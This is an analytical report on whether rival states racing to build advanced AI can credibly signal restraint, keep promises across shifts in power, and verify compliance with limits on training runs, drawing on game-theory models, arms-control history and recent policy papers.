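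The Shenzhen promise to keep humans involved in military decisions gives up a military use of AI, but a state could quietly restore that use by changing software. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that tell developers how a model should behave, but note that anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo such training. A state would send a clearer signal by scrapping equipment, as Gorbachev did with his tanks.

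Only a country that controls the supply of advanced chips can send the last signal in the table. Selling them strengthens the rival, so a state bent on dominance would give up more than one that wanted only to be safe, and it could not easily take back chips it had delivered. A suspicious rival might still attribute the sale to lobbying by chipmakers. In his 2025 dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao argues that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to erode, and he explains American chip controls this way. By the same reasoning, a state gives up little by lifting controls that are about to stop working. It can also sell chips while racing at full speed, so the sale shows only that it is willing to let the rival keep up.

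Patell and Guest also propose a more speculative signal, based on reducible costs. A state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the state broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An honest state would therefore lose little by the arrangement, while one planning to defect would risk losing the chips. But a state with powerful enough AI might take the chips back by force, or be so rich by then that losing them wouldn't matter.

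### When the rival hears the wrong message

Even a well-chosen signal can fail. Patell and Guest warn that new American rules on weapons developed with AI might suggest that such weapons were close, and so speed up the race the rules were meant to slow. A rival that already believes the sender is hostile may also see restraint as part of a deception, as some American officials did in 1989.

Companies' actions can also lead rivals to misread a government's intentions. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Xiao examined more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and estimated what would have happened without the program's release. He found that the release led to a significant increase in the Chinese military's publications on AI. He also found that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's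 abilities as a sign of American power, even though the American government had sent no message.

The same confusion could spoil a sincere offer. If Washington promised restraint the same month an American company released a much stronger model, Beijing might reasonably give more weight to the model. CSET's brief recommends that governments and companies coordinate their messages, since compatible ones are more believable, but also notes that companies' interests may differ from their home country's. A company may also slow down for its own reasons, such as cost, and its government can then take credit for restraint it did nothing to cause.

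## Judging whether a sincere promise would last

Suppose state A offers to share the benefits of AI and never to threaten state B's survival, and its signals convince B that the offer is sincere. B may still refuse, because A will decide again whether to keep its promise once it is ahead, and by then it may have both the power and a reason to break it. This is a commitment problem, and better evidence about what A wants today does not solve it.

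### Why rivals who understand each other can still fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer was that they hide their strength and resolve from each other. But he also showed that they can fail even when neither hides anything, because one of them would later have an incentive to break the agreement.

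His simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. A truce would suit them both, but with no sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on the other's promise. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. A state whose rival had gained a decisive strategic advantage would be similarly unable to retaliate, unlike the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

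The problem can also build up over time. If A is growing stronger, it will be able to demand more later, whatever it promises now, and B will have to give way. B may therefore do better to start a preventive war now, while its chances are better. Fearon stresses that B need not expect A ever to attack, because B fears the peace it would later have to accept. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of enough oil would have given it great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

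B's own inability to commit adds to the problem. If B could commit to fighting later rather than giving in, A would gain no leverage by growing stronger, and B would have no reason to fight now.

Signals and inspections can even make conflict more likely by revealing that a rival's terms are unacceptable. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and went to war after it became more confident that it could not accept his terms.

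### How large a shift a deal can survive

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 10 in this period and in each of the next three, or 40 in all. These figures are illustrative and separate from the payoffs in the race example. Either state can start a conflict, which lowers each side's payoff by 2, once, and the winner takes everything from then on. B has a 50% chance of winning today but will have only a 10% chance from the next period on, because A's AI is improving.

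Acting now is worth 18 to B, which is half of 40, minus 2 in losses from the conflict. An equal split would give each side 20, so both would prefer it to a conflict. But once A is ahead, B could get only 1 by fighting, which is 10% of the remaining 30, minus the same losses of 2. A then has no reason to leave B more than 1. A can hand over at most the present 10 today, so its best believable offer is worth 11 to B. Since 11 is less than 18, B acts now, and both end up worse off than under the equal split.

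If B's chance falls only to 40%, fighting later would be worth 10 to B. The best offer is then worth 20, and a deal is possible. The deal fails if B's chance falls below about 33%.

This assumes A, once ahead, demands the most that B would accept. If A instead kept only what it could secure by fighting, B would get 15 in the first case, which is still less than 18.

Powell generalized this reasoning. Bargaining fails when the amount one side could get by fighting grows in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what both sides could get by fighting. Here the surplus is 40 − 18 − 18, or 4. If B's chance drops to 10%, fighting in the next period would be worth 25 to A, up from 18 today. That gain of 7 exceeds the surplus, so bargaining would fail.

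Powell also worked out how the size of the tolerable shift depends on how destructive the conflict would be. If fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and both states care enough about the future, they fight when the chance of winning shifts by more than

d / (1 − d)

If fighting would destroy 10% of what is at stake, a shift in power of just over 11 percentage points is enough to break a sincere promise. If fighting would destroy 20%, the shift has to be 25 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, which is one reason to expect nuclear powers to behave differently.

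The same condition explains why some concessions are dangerous. Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 were sources of military power, as advanced chips are now, so whoever gave them up would be weaker in the next negotiation. In a model of Fearon's that Powell examines, states can avoid war if each concession shifts power only a little, but a large enough shift leads to war. A treaty that required B to hand over most of its chips at once would therefore be riskier for B than one that let it hand them over gradually.

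### Why sudden gains from AI are the problem

In the example, the speed of B's decline matters more than how far it eventually falls. Suppose B's chance of winning still ends at 10%, but falls there gradually, to 40%, 25% and then 10% over the three later periods. A can now make an acceptable offer at every stage. Its best offers are worth 20, 13 and then 10 to B, while fighting is worth 18, 10 and then 3. The two states can keep adjusting their bargain if AI improves gradually, but not if AI that does AI research turns a small lead into an overwhelming one within months.

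AI may also make the future much more valuable than the present. The table shows what happens if each later period is worth 100 instead of 10, while the present is still worth 10 and conflict still subtracts 2.

| B's later chance of winning | Value of each later period | Acting now is worth | Best offer is worth | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 18 | 20 | Yes |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 11 | No |
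| 40% | 100 | 153 | 128 | No |
| 10% | 100 | 153 | 38 | No |

With growth on this scale, a fall from 50% to 48% would be enough to break the deal. A can hand over only present wealth, which is very small compared with the future wealth it can't reliably promise to share. A deal is at less risk if the cost of conflict also grows.

Growth also makes a broken promise harder to punish. In the original example, B would accept a deal if it could count on receiving 8 of the later 30. Once ahead, A could leave B only 1. A would gain 7 by breaking its promise, so any penalty above 7 would deter it. If each later period is worth 100, the penalty has to exceed 115. A fine or a loss of trade that looks prohibitive today might be a minor expense for a country with very powerful AI.

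If B's AI keeps pace, B's chance of winning stays near 50% and the problem largely disappears. If A instead gains a temporary lead, B's chance might drop to 10% for one period and then recover to 50%. During that period, A could get 25 by attacking but at most 22 by keeping the peace, so now the leader is tempted to fight. But Patell and Guest point out that a temporary leader's promise has to hold only until the others catch up.

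An analyst should therefore ask how quickly each government expects the balance of power to shift, and how long it expects a lead to last. A government that expects slow progress can accept a promise that would be worthless to one that expects a sudden breakthrough.

### Whether a nuclear power would attack to stop a rival

In AI, acting now could mean attacking the rival's programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a world in which states respond to any bid for unilateral dominance with preventive sabotage, and others have proposed using this idea to enforce agreements. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND's Karl Mueller lists options ranging from cyberattacks and sabotage of power supplies to assassinations and missile strikes. Some would have very little downside for the attacker,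 and it is hard to threaten retaliation against an attacker that expects to stay hidden. Desperate states have also started disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate.

Such an attack might not work, for practical reasons. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, and sees no obvious point at which to strike. Mueller adds that an attack small enough to conceal may do only limited damage. China might also prefer to let American companies take the lead, and then to copy their work and put it to better use.

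Fearon, whose 1995 article explains why a preventive attack can be rational, doubts that AI would give nuclear powers a good enough reason for one. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI would not cancel the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. AI would change this only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a near-perfect missile shield.

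A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds of success. The target could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons in new places. A missile shield would face similar difficulties, and a rival could get around it by smuggling small bombs into the country.

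Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. If he is right, a state that got much richer through AI would still find it very dangerous to invade a nuclear rival or force it to surrender something vital, so AI could reduce B's ability to protect its most vital interests far less than the fall to 10% implies.

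This is a strong argument against panic, but it doesn't remove the commitment problem. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken a country's current deterrent, and that the rush to restore it might itself be dangerous. He also expects AI to help in fights over less vital territory, and mentions that it could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Promises about such matters could still break down when the balance of power shifts.

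Mistaken beliefs could also lead to war, for example if a government wrongly thought its submarines were about to become visible. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces. He notes that Washington has little control over this, because companies seeking investors have strong incentives to make such claims.

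### What the United States could promise

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines a promise the United States could make not to "trample" its rivals, meaning threaten their survival. The promise would have to hold even if the United States had AI that made this easy. It would not require the United States to slow down or give up its lead.

In their model, a promise backed by a penalty is believable only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from dominating its rivals. Patell and Guest share much of Katzke and Futerman's doubt about such devices, but examine a wide range of options.

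| Measure | How it would work | How well it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | A government that breaks its word loses reputation | Weakly. Voters may not object to a breach that benefits them, and other countries may be unable to punish it |
| Cautious officials and strict internal rules | People or procedures stand in the way of misuse | Weakly. Officials leave or change their minds, and governments can rewrite rules |
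| More power for Congress over the use of force | A president who wants to strike first faces more scrutiny | Somewhat better, if the law covers AI weapons and covert action |
| Escrow | A third party holds assets that the United States loses if it breaks its promise | Promising, but the amount may have to be enormous |
| AI that can't or won't help with trampling | The systems lack the ability or refuse the request | Completely if it worked, but nobody can yet build it reliably or prove it to a rival |
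| Active shields | Weapons fire only after an enemy attacks | Well in principle, if they make up most of the arsenal and nobody can fool them |
| Automatic degradation | Key assets shut down if the United States strikes first | Well in principle, but a false alarm could be disastrous |

The measures that the United States could adopt soonest have loopholes. A bill introduced in Congress in 2014 defined a "significant armed conflict" as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no troops and be over in hours. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees about a covert action within 48 hours of approving it, but exceptions could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

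If the United States got its escrowed assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Chips kept abroad and used remotely avoid this problem, because they can stay in escrow indefinitely. Taking them back by force would also be difficult, because the United States would have to deal with the host country and the rival at the same time.

Automatic degradation has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A trigger for AI would be harder to design, because a machine would have to detect a first strike even if either side tried to deceive it. Narrower limits are easier to design, since a weapon that disables itself outside a certain area, for example, only has to track its location.

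AI itself creates two further difficulties: a harmless system could help invent a weapon that works without it, and it could help build a successor that lacks its restrictions. Patell and Guest consider making every system refuse to help create an unrestricted one. But this would be extremely hard to achieve, and it could make mistakes permanent by preventing people from changing the goals of later systems.

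Patell and Guest conclude that it would be very hard to make a believable promise to a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts. If preventive war would do the rival 20 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100, the rival should hold back as long as it puts the chance of being trampled below 20%. For example, if it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get one and a 50% chance that it would then use it, the overall chance is 15%. Modest reassurance may be enough to keep it there. If the first two doubts disappear, the chance rises to 50%, and reassurance would have to bring it back below 20%.

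One objection is that this would be a concession to hostile countries. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit by avoiding a very damaging war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes chose nuclear forces that favored stability over the ability to win.

Patell and Guest find it harder to answer the worry that commitments may invite coercion. If the United States could bind itself convincingly, a rival could threaten preventive war unless Washington accepted further limits, such as a promise not to use AI to defend an ally. A country that can't bind itself is harder to pressure this way. They suggest focusing on mechanisms that work only for reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. By that standard, weapons that can't operate inside a rival's borders look safer than a general escrow fund, because a rival could demand that almost any condition be attached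 to the fund. But a threat of war would be less believable if, as Fearon argues, nuclear deterrence survives.

### Whether later governments and companies would keep the promise

So far the analysis has treated A as a single actor that changes its mind only when its interests change, but real governments also change hands. Powell lists the fact that one Congress cannot bind another among the reasons bargainers cannot commit themselves. For example, the United States entered the agreement with Iran under President Obama in 2015 and left it under President Trump in 2018.

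The risk adds up over time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that each new American administration would use a decisive advantage to trample its rivals. Over five administrations, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%. If the rival in the previous example, which could tolerate a 20% risk, were sure that the United States would gain the advantage, it would have reason to attack even if it fully trusted the president who made the promise. Promises that have to last only a few years are therefore easier to believe. Patell and Guest also recommend continuous diplomacy, so that each government renews the assurance and its rivals can notice a change in attitude.

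New leaders may also be less hostile than their predecessors. Mueller criticises forecasts that assume dramatic technological change while the hostility between Washington and Beijing stays the same. Both countries will have new leaders in the foreseeable future, so a state deciding whether to fight now should consider that relations could improve as well as worsen.

Washington may promise not to use a decisive advantage it doesn't yet have, but a private American company may gain that advantage first. Patell and Guest think the government's promise still matters, because the government could buy the company's systems or bring the company under closer control. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control such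 a company at all. They would then have less reason both to fear a deliberate American attack and to rely on an American promise.

A promise to B should therefore say what the government will require of its companies, and give the government the legal power to require it. Powell finds that bargaining between states can also fail because groups within one state can't trust each other to share the gains. A government and a company that each feared losing control of a powerful system might behave this way, each rushing to secure it first.

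A state that doubts all these assurances can reduce how much it depends on them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises that, whoever is ahead, the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. In the example, such measures would slow the fall in B's chance of winning, so A could still make an offer worth accepting.

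## Judging whether cheating would be caught in time

Even if states A and B would both gain from restraint, and each believes the other's promise is sincere and likely to last, each still has to know whether it would notice a breach in time to respond. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by feigning cooperation when the chance of timely exposure is below about 31%. Inspectors could raise that chance, but rivals have seldom agreed to let them in.

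### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections can prove a state isn't arming but also give its rival information that would help in a war. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, neither side would need to trust the other, which would resolve the fear of secret cheating that is usually blamed for the rarity of arms control. But inspectors looking for a banned weapon would also learn other things, such as where a base is weak or what else it holds.

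In the model, state B may arm in secret, and state A watches for signs of it. B decides whether to admit A's monitors, and A can respond to what it learns by arming or attacking. A deal has to pass two tests.

The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that running a secret programme leaves B 0.1 worse off each month and has a 5% chance of success each month. Compared with being caught, success would leave B 10 better off and keeping the deal would leave it 3 better off. Ignoring discounting, a month of cheating gains B 0.4 on average (5% of 10, minus 0.1), so B will keep its word if that month carries at least a 13% chance of losing the deal (0.4 divided by 3). Success would itself reveal the cheating, which accounts for 5 percentage points. A's monitoring has to supply the rest, which requires about a 9% chance each month of catching an unfinished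 programme. If B's chance of success doubles to 10% a month, the required chance of detection rises to 22%.

The security requirement limits how much access A's monitors can have. As their access improves, A learns more about how to attack, and at some point it would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. If A reaches that point when its monitors catch 15% of unfinished programmes a month, a deal is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one.

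The model also implies that monitoring never has to be perfect. If inspections revealed nothing useful in war, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because A could respond to a breach just as it would have responded without a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm. The model may overstate the prospects for a deal on AI, since a state that has paused its own work might need months to restart.

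Their most vivid evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Full access would have proved that Iraq was complying but also exposed Saddam to a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide. A government that sees a rival refuse access to a data centre could make the same mistake.

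Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. They didn't need inspectors to count battleships, because these took years to build in open yards where spies could see them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Britain objected that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

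Cold War negotiators solved this problem in talks on medium-range missiles. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. By then, a new Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power, so the better inspection scheme does not fully explain the agreement.

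Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings accounted for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since they chose the settings for their variety and other obstacles were present in each.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to two features. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. The harder the uses are to distinguish, the more monitoring a deal needs.

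The second feature is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology also learn about many other things. A visit to a commercial drone factory, for example, could reveal trade secrets and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these features to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

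| | Military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish | Military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow military use** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970 and early spacecraft. States reached agreements in both. | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached agreements in three, two of them with intrusive inspections. |
| **Wide use** | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Limits exist in all, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, spacecraft since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology has an agreement, and it lacks verification. |

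(The rows are a simplification, because 11 of the episodes combine wide use in one sphere with narrow use in the other. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but few civilian ones, while the reverse is true of chemical technology.)

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". By their count, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. That record is impressive, but they rated both the technologies and the outcomes, and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. For motor vehicles, they record no agreement but also no sign that states considered one.

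Technologies that moved from one cell to another provide better evidence. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, armies and companies depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed for inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

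Two papers give partly different explanations for why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in the 1970s, after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe agree that satellites helped, but argue that the missiles had also changed. Military rockets had moved into hardened silos, while larger civilian ones still used well-known launch sites, so the two were easier to tell apart. If both explanations are right, monitoring can improve either because observers get better instruments or because the activity becomes easier to recognise.

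### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, but this is an extrapolation, because their data leave out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as microprocessors. AI also covers several things that a treaty might limit separately. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written at OpenAI, applies their framework to each stage of a model's development and use, and finds that computing power is the most promising place to look for a distinction between civilian and military activity.

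Even so, military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, because the same chips can serve both. A treaty that capped every large training run, whoever ordered it, would avoid this problem, since inspectors would have to measure only the size of each run. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles and so avoided having to tell army trucks from civilian ones. But they would have had to give up every civilian vehicle, just as a general cap on training would require both countries to give up some medical and commercial AI.

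Under a cap of this kind, training compute would sit close to warships in the table, because it would be fairly easy to see but risky to let a rival inspect closely. A limit only on training AI for military use would leave training compute in the dead zone.

Model capabilities are harder to limit because they fit the dead zone well. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could be adapted for battlefield triage, and Hickey argues that models become harder to classify as they become more general. An inspector would also need access to the model itself, which may be its owner's most valuable secret.

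Some military applications are easier to monitor than others. An outsider may be able to count armed aircraft but not see whether software or a person chooses their targets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, because they can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the system behind it. But a breach may become visible only after it has done damage. Trump and Xi's promise in Shenzhen has this weakness, since a government could learn only after an attack, if at all, that a machine had made a military decision.

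The table sets out what each kind of limit would require. The entries are judgements based on these arguments.

| What the treaty limits | What an inspector would have to observe | What else this would disclose | When a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Chip stocks, how the chips are connected and how heavily they are used | How fast the country can mobilise compute, and which sites do secret work | During the run, if monitoring is continuous |
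| Model capabilities | The model, under test | Commercial secrets and the model's weaknesses | After training, once someone tests it |
| Military use | Software, procedures and sometimes operations | How the armed forces fight | Often only after use |

### What monitoring a training run would involve

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published in War on the Rocks in August, examines an agreement of the first kind. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on specified chips, and let monitors follow it. Both could keep building more powerful models. The purpose would be to give each side warning of what the other was doing.

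National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run technical body would compare those records with chip inventories and other evidence. If they didn't match, the body could ask for access under agreed rules.

A large training run needs thousands of chips, cooling and a great deal of power, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Like a missile silo, it is therefore harder to hide. But the same cluster may also serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so its use is harder to verify, as with a fermenter that can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Sharing even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable the country's computing is, and a rival could store the data and extract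 more from them later with better AI.

Daley's answer is "filterability", which means that monitors should receive proof of compliance separately from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what they took away. The sensor in the INF negotiations did this for missiles. For AI, chips might use cryptography to confirm how much work they had done without revealing what the work was. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. No one knows whether the method would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

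Better monitoring tools don't necessarily make agreement easier. AI that helps inspectors detect breaches also helps them infer secrets, so the inspected state may release less data. The other side is then less certain and asks for more access. Critics at home can use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive inspections.

The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 show how political that standard can be. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would accept rather than on any measurement. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. However, Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or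 social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of her book.

Daley's agreement would probably attract only states that expect a small lead to be temporary, because a state that hoped to turn its lead into a lasting monopoly would gain from surprise. Negotiators would also have to keep revising the training-compute threshold, because more efficient methods produce more capable models with the same computation, and some models improve without new training when they run longer on a question.

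In detecting cheating, timing matters as much as accuracy. Daley observes that a system that detects a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

### How the time to respond shrinks

Monitoring that works well at first may become inadequate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause their most advanced AI while their stock of computing power keeps growing. A country that breaks the pause in the second year can therefore advance much faster than one that breaks it on the first day.

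In the main example, the follower is six months behind. It initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods, and the rest from its own research. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Because compute doubles every six months, the follower could catch up faster after a pause. It would need 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

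This catch-up time is the leader's chance to notice and respond. If monitors uncover a secret programme at a rate of m per month, the chance that they do so within w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

Gan assigns a payoff of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to a successful secret advance and 1 to an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 1 otherwise, so cheating is no better than restraint once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. These payoffs differ from those of states A and B, but the threshold is almost the same.

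At the start of the pause, monitors can reach the 32% chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating if they would take an average of 31 months to find a secret programme. Two years later, the same effort would give only a 17% chance, and monitoring would have to be about twice as intense to restore the deterrent. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. In the example, they reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months.

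| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The response takes two months to begin | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and monitors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
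| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable, as long as compute keeps growing during a pause and monitoring becomes neither cheaper nor more valuable. The result is a serious problem for long pauses, such as the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed. It also suggests that a treaty should tighten its detection standards over time. A ten-month delay in detecting cheating might be acceptable at the start of the pause but would be too long a year later.

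There is the least time to catch cheating when rivals are close. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months and require about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the first day. The modelling of unequal races suggested that a laggard has more reason to reject a pause, so a large gap may make a pause harder to negotiate but easier to police.

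Three features of the model affect how far its dates can be relied on. First, it treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart after 36 months and still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. The shrinking window is therefore dangerous only if a country can exploit a temporary lead.

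Second, deterring a rival from cheating takes less monitoring than stopping one that cheats anyway. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring six times as intense. Under Gan's assumptions, this would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

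Third, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it gives away. If Coe and Vaynman are right, more intense monitoring will also reveal more secrets, so a state might end it on security grounds well before it became too expensive.

The payoffs assume a less dangerous race than the one in the scenario behind the model, where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At 80%, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so detection would not deter cheating. Six months of safety research would make the threat to restart believable, and cooperation could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

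### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

So far, better information has helped unless it assisted an attacker. It can also do harm by showing rivals which of them is ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with the figures used earlier, two states that believed they were evenly matched could both pause. If inspections then revealed that one had a 73% chance of winning at equal effort, both would race.

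*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, finds a related effect in a model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. This result depends on the first team to finish gaining an enormous advantage, and on teams being able to improve their chances by neglecting safety. A team that knows its rivals are close then has a strong reason to neglect safety. This knowledge is presumably most harmful when a small lead makes victory much more likely, which is the kind of race that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager usually find more dangerous.

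These models concern knowledge of a rival's strength, which is different from evidence that the rival is keeping its promise. In a stag hunt, inspections can give each state the assurance it needs without revealing who is ahead. This is another reason for the filtering that Daley recommends. But if filtering hides how far behind a rival is, a state can't work out how quickly it would need to detect a breach.

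### Whether AI is worse than every earlier case

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) goes further than most sceptics. He concludes that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on all eight dimensions he compares: strategic value, the difficulty of separating military from civilian uses, verification, the reputational damage from cheating, barriers to entry, the availability of substitutes, the time scale, and the overlap of economic and military motives.

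A score of eight out of eight is less decisive than it sounds because the dimensions overlap, so one underlying difficulty counts several times. For example, AI is hard to verify partly because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate, which is also why economic and military motives coincide.

Dasdan calls verification impossible because AI development takes place in software, and developers can copy models and train them covertly. This argument applies well to limits on capabilities but poorly to limits on large training runs, which leave physical evidence. Coe and Vaynman's model and Gan's also both show that verification doesn't have to be perfect. The comparison with biological weapons overstates how well that ban was policed. The treaty had no verification, and the Soviet Union cheated for about 14 years before a defector supplied the decisive evidence. Cheating on a cap on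 training compute looks easier to catch in time than cheating on the biological weapons ban has been.

The evidence on barriers to entry is mixed. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 matched leading reasoning models with far less training compute. That makes any fixed compute threshold less reliable. However, only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and two countries are well ahead of the rest.

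Dasdan also points to the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. This shows how fast restraint can collapse when each side is already trying to destroy the other's forces. It is weaker evidence about rivals at peace, who can still lose a great deal by starting a race.

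Gan's argument about timing is stronger. A battleship took years to build, so a spy's report was still useful if it arrived six months late. In Gan's main example, two years into a pause, a warning six months after the breach would be too late.

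## Building an agreement that each side has reason to keep

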